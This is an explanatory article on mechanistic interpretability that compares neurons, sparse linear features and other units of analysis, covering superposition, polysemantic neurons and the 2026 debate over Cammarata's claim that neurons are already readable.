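# Choosing the units for reverse-engineering neural networks: neurons, sparse linear features and their rivals

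## Why reverse-engineering a network means choosing its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network does its job well. Nothing in that procedure records what any of these numbers is for. Working this out afterwards is called reverse-engineering the network.

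*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, traces efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks to the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, still the standard way to train them. Rumelhart and his co-authors went through their small network activation by activation and weight by weight, and checked whether the procedure it had learned matched a human's idea of how to do the task. Nobody can do that by hand for a network with billions of weights.

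Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a closer comparison, with software, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022. He likened a trained network to a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. The weights correspond to the program's instructions, and the numbers the network computes as it runs correspond to the contents of the computer's memory. Someone who reverse-engineers a program has to find out which stretches of memory belong together as one variable, and what each variable stands for. Olah contends that this is also the central task in reverse-engineering neural networks. Most of the disagreement about units of analysis is about how to do it.

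### What there is to take apart

A neural network works in steps called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. Each number the network computes for a given input is an activation, and a layer's activations, in order, form its activation vector. This vector is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each activation. Two activations give a point on a sheet of paper, and three give a point in a room. We can't picture a space with 512 axes, but the same arithmetic applies there.

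Today's language models are transformers, and a transformer has a particular layout. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. Every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. The running vector is the residual stream, and the habit of treating it as a channel through which all the parts of the model communicate goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A standard layer makes two additions. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then the feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), does further work on each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the sum for layer ℓ is

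h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (what attention adds) + (what the MLP adds),

where h stands for the residual stream. Because every layer only adds, the vector at any depth equals the original vector for the token plus everything that the blocks have contributed so far.

The MLP contains the neurons. Its output is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, which is easier to follow one neuron at a time. Each neuron has one weight for each number in the residual stream. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function σ to get its activation. The original transformer used ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activation. The MLP then adds the scaled vectors from all its neurons to the residual stream. An MLP typically has many more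 neurons than the residual stream has numbers (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

### Fewer descriptions

We need to divide a network into parts because it has too many possible states to describe its behavior in each one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, which is tiny by modern standards. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, there would be 2^512 combinations, a number with 155 digits, while physicists' estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about 80. Real activations take many values between off and fully on, so the true count is far larger.

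Now suppose each of the 512 parts can be understood separately. A researcher then needs only 512 descriptions, one for each part, and can work out the meaning of any combination from the descriptions of its active parts. With n parts, the number of descriptions needed falls from 2^n to n. Programmers rely on the same reduction when they read code, since nobody understands a program by listing every state of its memory.

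This requires parts that can be understood separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a network's activations decomposable if they can be described by features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. (A feature is, roughly, a property that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French".) Suppose a neuron signals French when a second neuron is off and cookery when the second one is on. It would need a separate description for each setting of the second neuron, and if every part depended on every other in this way, the number of descriptions would rise back to 2 to the power n. Milder dependence is manageable. If the 512 parts interacted only in pairs, one would also need notes on 130,816 pairs, which is tedious but feasible, unlike writing 2 to the power 512 descriptions.

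Real images and sentences occupy only a small part of the space of all possible inputs, but that part is still enormous, since an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side. Olah therefore gave up his earlier idea that it might be enough to understand a network on such inputs. Other ways round the problem have limits. Researchers can study networks with very few inputs, or explain a network's behaviour only near one example, as methods that highlight an image's influential pixels do.

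Transformers with attention but no MLPs are one exception, because researchers can write their computation directly in terms of inputs and outputs and skip the intermediate activations. This stops working once the model has an MLP. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model with an MLP for this reason, and called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

Interpreting the weights also requires choosing parts. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one, much as the instruction y = x + 5 describes how y depends on x. We can't interpret that instruction without knowing what x and y represent. So we have to identify the network's variables before we interpret its weights, or at least at the same time.

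All of this shows what a person would need in order to understand a large network, but not that networks are built that way. In their paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues list decomposability as a hypothesis and suspect that it is widespread. It could hold for some of what a network does and fail for the rest.

### The network does not come with its parts marked

Programmers have some help with dividing up memory because computers handle data in bytes, so most bytes hold one thing and the divisions are often easy to guess. The obvious counterpart in a network is the neuron. There is reason to expect neurons to be meaningful, because the function σ acts on each neuron's total separately, which makes the axes of the space of neuron activations different from all other directions in it. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors say that such a space has a privileged basis. This encourages features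 to line up with single neurons during training, but they stress that features often don't.

The residual stream lacks even this incentive, at least in theory. If someone rotated every vector in the stream in the same way and adjusted the weights that read from it to undo the rotation, the model would compute exactly what it did before, even though the individual numbers in the stream would be different. The individual coordinates should therefore have no particular meaning, though this is not quite true in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines evidence that the coordinates have some special status in trained models. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, because Adam rescales its updates for each coordinate separately. Such a side effect of training gives little reason to think that a particular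 coordinate represents something.

If single neurons may not be the right units, there are too many alternatives to test one by one. Mueller and colleagues point out that a researcher could in principle test every group of neurons without adding anything to the network, but a layer of n neurons has 2 to the power n groups. There are also infinitely many directions that do not line up with neurons, and finding the interesting ones takes an extra tool, such as a second network trained on the first one's activations.

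Researchers doubt that neurons are the right units because they have observed some that are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Barez and colleagues define polysemantic more strictly: the neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must alter the model's behaviour with respect to both. Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are, and whether better methods of reading them would make some of the apparent polysemanticity disappear.

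### Two neurons, two properties, wrong axes

A neuron can look muddled even when nothing in the network is. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent whether a text is in French and whether it is a legal text. Training has placed "French text" along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "legal text" along (−0.6, 0.8). A French novel, with French at strength 5, gives the activations 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). An English contract, with legal at strength 5, gives (−3, 4). If a text is both, the two vectors add.

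We can recover the strength of a property by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the property's direction and adding the products. For the French novel, the French direction gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, and the legal direction gives −0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 0. The other values in the table are calculated the same way.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along "French" | Reading along "legal" |
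|---|---|---|---|---|
| English novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French novel | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| English contract | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| French contract | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Neuron 2 is active for both French novels and English contracts, so someone who studies it alone will label it polysemantic. The size of its activation doesn't distinguish the two, since a value of 3 could come from the French property at strength 5 or the legal property at strength 3.75. But the two readings on the right separate the properties exactly in every row, because the two directions are at right angles and a step along one doesn't change the reading along the other.

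The layer has two dimensions, enough for the two properties it represents. The only problem is that its axes don't line up with the directions that represent those properties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the architecture sets the coordinate axes while training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match.

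The −3 in the example would be impossible for a neuron with ReLU, which cannot output a negative number. The English contract would come out as (0, 4), giving readings of 2.4 for French and 3.2 for legal, so a purely English document would register as partly French. Errors like this push features towards the neuron axes. The push is weaker where activations can take either sign, as in the gated MLPs of models such as Llama 3, which multiply two numbers to get each activation.

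Wrong axes are only one cause of polysemantic neurons. A layer may also represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and then no choice of perpendicular axes can give every feature its own. Bricken and colleagues describe a third cause, in which training favours a neuron that responds to several things. Suppose a network must predict the next word from a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three words in the rest. Its average error, on the usual logarithmic scale, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on prediction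 therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Rotating the axes cannot separate those meanings, because the neuron's state is the same for A and B.

So the sight of a neuron that responds to two things leaves the cause open, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The French and legal example has a deeper problem, which is that it assumed from the start that "French" and "legal" were the right parts. The perpendicular directions "French plus legal" and "French minus legal" also rebuild every vector in the table without error. So do the two neurons, and so does any of the infinitely many other pairs of perpendicular axes. We therefore need some reason beyond exact reconstruction to treat "French" and "legal" as the real parts.

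Elhage and colleagues faced this question when they tried to define a feature. They first considered any function of the input, but then a mixture of cat and car would qualify just as well as cat. They also considered any property that humans can understand, but this would exclude properties that a network uses and people do not yet understand, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure in a protein-folding model. They ended up working with a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be divided, and concedes that this is fuzzier. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still do not commit to a precise mathematical form.

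### Five tests for a unit

Researchers have no agreed definition of a unit, so they judge a proposed one by how useful it is. Papers word the criteria differently, but most are versions of the same five.

A unit should be readable, meaning that a person can say when it is active and what follows when it is, and that this description stays accurate on new examples. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this by showing people an explanation and testing how much better they predict the model's behaviour than people who have not seen it.

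A set of units should be sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Ten thousand units are manageable if only a dozen matter for a given sentence. Sparsity also gives a reason to choose between the pairs of axes above. The novel in French and the contract in English each need one active number if the axes are "French" and "legal", and two if the axes are the neurons or the sum and difference. This is a strong reason to prefer "French" and "legal" only if the properties that networks represent are sparse. Bricken and colleagues call that a long-standing hypothesis and give a few known examples to support it.

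A description should be faithful, meaning that it behaves as the network does, including when someone changes a part. If a researcher sets the "French" unit to zero, the model should lose its ability to use French but keep its knowledge of law. Barez and colleagues use such experiments to ask whether removing the unit harms the behaviour, whether the behaviour survives when only that unit is left, and whether other behaviours stay the same.

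The description should also be complete, leaving out little of the layer's activity. A common measure is the share of the variation in the activations that the units fail to reconstruct. Another is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones.

Finally, the units should be stable. Repeating the extraction from a different random starting point should return much the same set. Researchers can check this by pairing units from the two runs and measuring how similar the directions in each pair are.

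A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. Neurons are complete, because together they are the layer's activity. They are also stable, because nobody has to extract them, so any two researchers who open the same network find the same ones. But they may be unreadable. The "French" direction alone is as readable as a unit can be, but it is incomplete. If the four kinds of text in the table are equally common, describing each by its French reading plus a fixed average value for legal leaves half of the variation in the activations unexplained.

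Readable units can be unfaithful as well. A direction may track French perfectly in a model that makes no use of it, since information can be present in a vector without affecting anything downstream. Mueller and colleagues warn about this with respect to sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to find sparse features. They class the method as correlational, so researchers need a separate experiment to test whether a unit it finds affects the model's behaviour. Such experiments have shown that adding or subtracting one direction in the residual stream moves a language model towards or away from refusing a request. As Barez and colleagues observe, this does not make the direction the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

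The tests also conflict. A layer's entire activation vector, treated as a single unit, is complete, faithful and stable, but it explains nothing. Splitting it into smaller units makes each one easier to describe, but the researcher has to make more choices, and any of them could divide the network where it has no natural boundary. How much weight each test deserves depends partly on the purpose. An incomplete set of units can be enough for an alarm that detects one dangerous behaviour, but not for showing that the behaviour is absent.

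### The candidates

There are five competing answers to which units to use. Neurons are the numbers that the MLP computes one by one, and researchers can use them without training anything further. Sparse linear features are directions in activation space, usually many more than there are neurons, of which only a few are active on any one input. Subspaces and curved shapes in activation space, such as planes and circles, are meant for properties that a single direction cannot represent. A fourth option is to divide the network's weights into components, rather than dividing its activations as the first three do. Finally, some researchers hold that no single kind of unit is correct, and that the right choice depends on what one wants to explain.

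## The case for neurons

The first argument for neurons is that the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. No other step in the MLP ties the computation to particular axes.

The residual stream has no special axes by design. If we rotate every vector h in it to Rh and replace the MLP's input weights W₁ with W₁Rᵀ, the weighted sums entering the neurons stay the same, because Rᵀ undoes the rotation and W₁RᵀRh = W₁h.

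Inside the MLP, rotating the axes changes the result. Suppose two ReLU neurons have the totals (3, −4), which ReLU turns into (3, 0). If we first rotate the totals by a quarter turn, they become (4, 3). ReLU leaves both numbers alone because they are positive, and rotating back gives (3, −4), which still contains the −4 that ReLU should have removed. A ReLU layer computes the same function only under trivial changes of axes, such as listing its neurons in a different order, or doubling a neuron's activation and halving its output vector. This is why researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis, while the residual stream has none by design.

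Neurons also have a practical benefit. Each has fixed input and output weights, so a researcher can work out how strongly an early neuron drives a later one by multiplying the early neuron's output weights by the later neuron's matching input weights and adding the products. This requires no text and no second network, but it leaves out the rescaling steps and any route through the layers in between.

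None of this guarantees that a neuron means anything to a person. A layer could compute the square of a number by adding up hundreds of ReLU neurons, each of which puts a small bend in the line at a different place. Each neuron would be necessary, but describing them one by one would not be useful, because the sensible description, "squares the number", applies only to the whole group. Experiments are needed to find out whether single neurons do jobs that people can recognise. The argument also covers only the MLPs, since attention adds to the residual stream without using neurons.

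### Early success in a vision network

The first detailed evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined its neurons one at a time and then the weights between them. They found neurons that detect edges and curves in the early layers, and neurons for floppy ears and wheels in later layers. The weights made sense as well. A car detector, for example, drew on neurons for windows in the upper part of its field of view and neurons for wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues cautioned that an understandable neuron need not be a simple one, but in their experience even neurons that seemed mysterious usually turned out to be doing something quite natural.

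The same work also found evidence against using neurons as units. One neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In one circuit, the car detector seemed to feed into several dog neurons in the next layer, as if training had stored "car" among units unrelated to cars. The researchers offered this circuit as an example of superposition. They could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1.

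Neurons looked less interpretable in language models. In 2023 OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron detects. Then GPT-4 used the explanation alone to guess the activation on each token, and the researchers compared the guesses with the real values. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this result as evidence of how common polysemantic neurons are. Also in 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron got zero, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. They proposed learned features as a more monosemantic unit, and most of the field adopted them.

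### The cat-and-car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata withdrew his earlier interpretation of this evidence. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that neurons in modern networks are mostly readable as they are. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, started OpenAI's labelling project and now works at Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research.

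His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron. He went back to the images that excite it and proposed that they share a V shape, found in the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that the neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train to the list of V shapes.

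Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model. That is a little worrying, because any handful of pictures has something in common if you look for it. A better test of a unifying description is whether it predicts images that weren't used to find it. The pool table and the train are strong evidence if Cammarata went looking for them because of the V, but much weaker evidence if they were among the images he started with. The effect of round shapes is harder to dismiss, because the description "cat or car" doesn't predict that a rounded shape should lower the activation.

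However, according to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. If a cat's face excites the neuron more than an equally sharp V on some other object, then "V shape" is only part of the description, and predicting the neuron's activity also requires mentioning cats and cars.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The two could agree on which images activate a neuron and still disagree about how many meanings it has. Cammarata, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything* (2026), thinks a neuron with several meanings still counts as a single unit because the network treats those meanings as similar. He also suggests trying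 to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. Using this method, he found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

### How a neuron picks up a second meaning

Cammarata calls his general account of how such neurons arise recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron that detects one thing starts to respond during training to something closely related, and later to something closely related to that. He describes a language-model neuron that first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The idea goes back to a subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on, but he had not yet watched neurons grow during training.

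Recursive generalization implies that a series of small steps connects a neuron's meanings. Under superposition, by contrast, training puts unrelated things on the same neuron because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. Many other pairings would have worked almost as well, so knowing one of the neuron's meanings tells a researcher very little about the others.

But a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost anything to anything, so a person who sees only the finished neuron could tell such a story about a random collection by supplying the missing links. Checkpoints from training show whether the links appeared in the order the story requires. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still gives messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they were expanding to respond to adjacent features.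 This is better evidence than a plausible story about the end result, though he chose the neurons and also judged what counts as adjacent.

One neuron in a large language model could easily have been evidence against his view. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali gave the same result. He had the unifying description before he checked it against these cases.

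He also now regards the car circuit in *Zoom In* as ordinary generalization. If training had hidden "car" among the dog neurons, later neurons would have to read that combination back out, and he finds that none do. *Zoom In* showed no other example in 2020, and he says he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape. This weakens the historical argument for superposition in vision networks, although superposition has other support from toy models and language models.

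Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data but with architectural improvements like those later designers introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks were broader, not more jumbled. For example, a single car neuron that covers many kinds of car in a small network splits into neurons for particular cars in larger ones. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things together, since the smallest networks should then have the most jumbled neurons.

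This is the strongest vision evidence in the essay, because the two theories lead to different predictions and the experiment varies the quantity that matters. It shows that messy deep layers can be avoided. But the improved network is different from the one that discouraged researchers, and a researcher who has to explain an existing model can't choose its architecture.

### From 1.7% to 90%

A neuron pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, counted as a separate unit. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

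Mowshowitz points out that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023. A third figure, from the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), helps to separate the causes of the difference. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

| Model and year of the labelling | Units examined | Condition for success | Share that met it |
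|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | A short explanation captures over half of the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, perhaps with related offshoots | about 90% |

The model is the same in the first two rows, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different condition. Under the strict 2023 condition, a neuron fails if its guessed activations have a correlation of 0.6 with the real ones, because they then account for only 36% of the variance (0.6²). Yet a person who looks at the passages that activate it most might see one obvious theme. A neuron can have a single main job even if nobody can predict its activations token by token, and such a neuron fails the 2023 condition but passes the other. Sampling error is small by comparison, at about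 four percentage points either way with 500 neurons.

Cammarata concedes much of this in a long note to the essay. He writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be detecting that the word "boat" comes next, which his tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. He would rather not give a single score, but did because early reviewers felt unanchored without one. Counting only strong activations, he estimates from relatively small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

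The last row also counts something different from the others, and this has to do with how modern neurons work.

### Two poles to a neuron

GPT-2's neurons have a nonlinear function much like ReLU, so their activations are either positive or very slightly negative. Qwen and most other recent models use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and computes two totals from the residual stream, the gate total g and the "up" total u. Its activation is

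a = SiLU(g) × u,

where SiLU(g) is g multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with g. For large positive g, SiLU(g) is nearly g. For negative g it is close to zero, and it never falls below about −0.28. Four examples show what this does to the activation.

| Gate total g | Up total u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

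The neuron can have large positive or large negative activations. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two have opposite effects and may well occur on different texts. Which one we call positive is a convention, because reversing the signs of both the up weights and the output vector changes the activation's sign but not the MLP's output.

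Describing the poles separately is therefore reasonable, but it raises the score. Suppose that in 20 neurons out of 100 the positive pole has one job and the negative pole has another, while the other 80 neurons have a single job each. Then only 80% of the neurons have a single job, but all of the poles do. The poles also share a gate, whose total usually has to be positive for a large activation of either sign, so they are not entirely separate units.

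### Which activations matter

Chris Potts of Stanford University described Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and one that does not make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Calling it little more than a hunch was fair on the evidence available that October. On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues followed with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), which tested the claim on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which only some of the blocks of neurons process any given token. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so this is not an independent check.

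Neurons could have failed as units in three ways. Single neurons might rarely have had an identifiable role. A neuron's strongest activations might have come from inputs too varied for any short description. Or the descriptions might have been too vague to predict when the neuron fires.

In their first experiment, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, and its average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This is surprisingly little. If activations followed a bell curve around zero, the strongest 7.8% would carry only about 38% of the total squared activation, and one would expect removing the rest to do serious harm. In Qwen, most of the effect comes from a neuron's extremes, meaning positive activations above the 97th percentile and negative ones below the 3rd.

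The result helps the case for neurons because much of the apparent mess lies in the weak activations, and explaining only the strongest few percent is far easier. But a model might lose a rare skill completely and show almost no change in average loss, because few passages of ordinary text call for that skill. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. In a gated neuron, two negative totals give a positive activation that is usually small, as in the last row of the table above. Strength alone is therefore an imperfect guide to which activations a model needs.

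### Roles instead of topics

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron by its computational role. Researchers usually describe a neuron by the texts that excite it, but whether those texts have one topic or several depends on how broadly one defines a topic. For a given activation, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and they call this the neuron's subcircuit on that input. They then cluster the subcircuits so that activations with similar causes and effects fall into one group, called a mode.

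Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the others for the model's output. The rest have few enough modes to describe. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. A person could easily treat these as one concept, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado" and Colorado gets tornadoes. Clustering by cause and effect doesn't rely on a person's interpretation, and it returns two modes. This answers Nanda's complaint about loose definitions much better than anything in the October essay, though the number of modes must still depend on how similar two subcircuits have to be for the method to group them.

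The neuron adds a multiple of the same output vector whether the text is about Colorado or a tornado, so a later neuron that distinguishes the two must combine this signal with others, perhaps from neurons for place names or weather. Tigges and colleagues trace two circuits in which the model disambiguates in this way.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach earlier, splitting polysemantic neurons into purer units by identifying the circuit relevant to each meaning. It treated this as a way to fix polysemantic neurons, while Tigges and colleagues treat it as a way to read neurons that mostly don't need fixing. In both cases, the unit with a single meaning is a neuron in a particular circuit, so describing a network this way takes more descriptions than there are neurons.

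Any method of this kind needs a control, because a sophisticated enough procedure might find a few tidy roles for anything. Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions, meaning arbitrary mixtures of neurons. If random directions sorted into modes just as neatly, the neatness would come from the clustering and would not be evidence that the neuron axes are special. A clear advantage for neurons would support the privileged-basis argument, although other, carefully chosen directions might still do better.

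### Predicting when a neuron fires

The remaining experiments test plain-language descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on each neuron. A judge model then received only the description.

In the simplest test, the judge had to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. This test is easy because the judge can pick out passages for a Colorado neuron just by noticing Colorado, without knowing whether the neuron also fires for Denver. An accuracy of 95% would also mean less in actual use. If a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred and the judge errs 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, then in 1,000 passages the judge would correctly flag about 9 or 10 and wrongly flag about 50, so about five out of six flags would be false.

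The second test is harder. The judge used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly, and the researchers put the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones. Removing the neuron raises the model's loss, and the simulation reversed 73% of the increase that the best achievable repair would reverse. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best repair would lower it by 0.008, the simulation would lower it by about 0.006. The test measures a description's faithfulness by how well the model works when the description stands in for the neuron. It also gives more weight than the 2023 labelling did to errors that affect the model. The remaining 27% is a substantial gap, and the test covers only strong activations.

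In the third test, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. An explanation made up to fit a list of examples would be unlikely to achieve this, so the test is the study's best evidence against the objection that people can find a common theme in any set of inputs after the fact. It shows that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly, but it doesn't rule out other triggers, and a test that rewards the strongest response could miss a rare one.

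Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They hold that a neuron's important firings serve a few functions, which a short description can capture. This claim is more modest than the claim that neurons are already monosemantic, and it is better supported.

### Combinations of neurons

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is compatible with the 90%, because a good label for every neuron would still fall far short of explaining how the neurons work together. Even GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

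Nanda makes a similar point about safety. A researcher may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that this understanding is complete. In a deliberately silly example in the Hindustan Times, he suggests that the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Describing each neuron separately would not reveal that combined role.

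*Zoom In* described a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves and together cover every orientation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this family has gaps, and that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that fill them. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts. These results come from the early layers, where the neurons were already readable, so Cammarata's explanation of the messy late layers does not apply. A defender of neurons could reply that a curve between two orientations weakly activates both neighbouring detectors. That may be right, but then the unit that represents the curve is a pattern across two neurons.

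Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations matter, and he has said that his news has limits and is not a full solution. He hopes understanding will accumulate, because each neuron that researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. He therefore thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to search it for one fuzzy concept such as deception, which probably has many smaller parts that nobody has yet named.

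## The case for sparse linear features

A property that corresponds to a pattern across several neurons is a direction in activation space. The pattern sets how much each neuron contributes, and a stronger property moves the activation vector further in that direction. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. The case for sparse linear features starts by treating directions as the units and rests on three claims.

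The case for sparse linear features depends on three claims. The first, linearity, is that a network represents each feature as a direction and adds the directions together when several features are present. The second, superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The third, sparsity, is that few features are active at once.

Any of these can be false while the others hold. The layer that represented French and legal texts along two perpendicular directions was linear but had no superposition. A layer might place the days of the week around a circle and still use only a few such properties at a time, which would make it sparse but not linear in the simple sense. If a layer held many more features than dimensions and most of them were active at once, nobody could work out from its activations which ones were active.

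### Why features might be directions

In a linear representation the activation vector is a weighted sum,

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

where x₁ is the strength of feature 1 and W₁ is its direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives nearly the same formula, with one vector for each concept. The claim covers only the step from strengths to activations. Working out whether a text is in French may take several layers of nonlinear computation.

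The main theoretical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions is that each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called a dot product. If "French" lies along (0.8, 0.6), a neuron in the next layer with weights (0.8, 0.6) responds to French in one step.

Nonlinear codes are possible but awkward. Elhage and colleagues describe one that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number. It keeps only the first decimal digit of x and writes the digits of y after it, so x = 0.37 and y = 0.52 become 0.352. To recover y, a later layer has to compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and drops back to 0 ten times. They estimate that each rise takes about 12 ReLU neurons, so saving one dimension takes about 120. The network also can't do much with y until it has unpacked it.

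They add that linear codes help a network generalise. If a later layer has learned how to treat French text, it will treat a French contract the same way, even if training contained no French contracts, because the French part of the vector is the same. For these reasons, training would tend to find linear codes, though there may be exceptions.

The best-known evidence predates transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that taking a small network's learned vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the usual test excludes the three input words from the possible answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often "king" itself.

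Evidence from modern models comes partly from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's activations. A linear probe does this with a single dot product. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a probe by Marks and Tegmark that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. Other probes recover places and dates. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can fit almost any labels for 4,000 examples, including random ones, so only its success on new examples counts as evidence. Even then, the model may never use the information that the probe finds.

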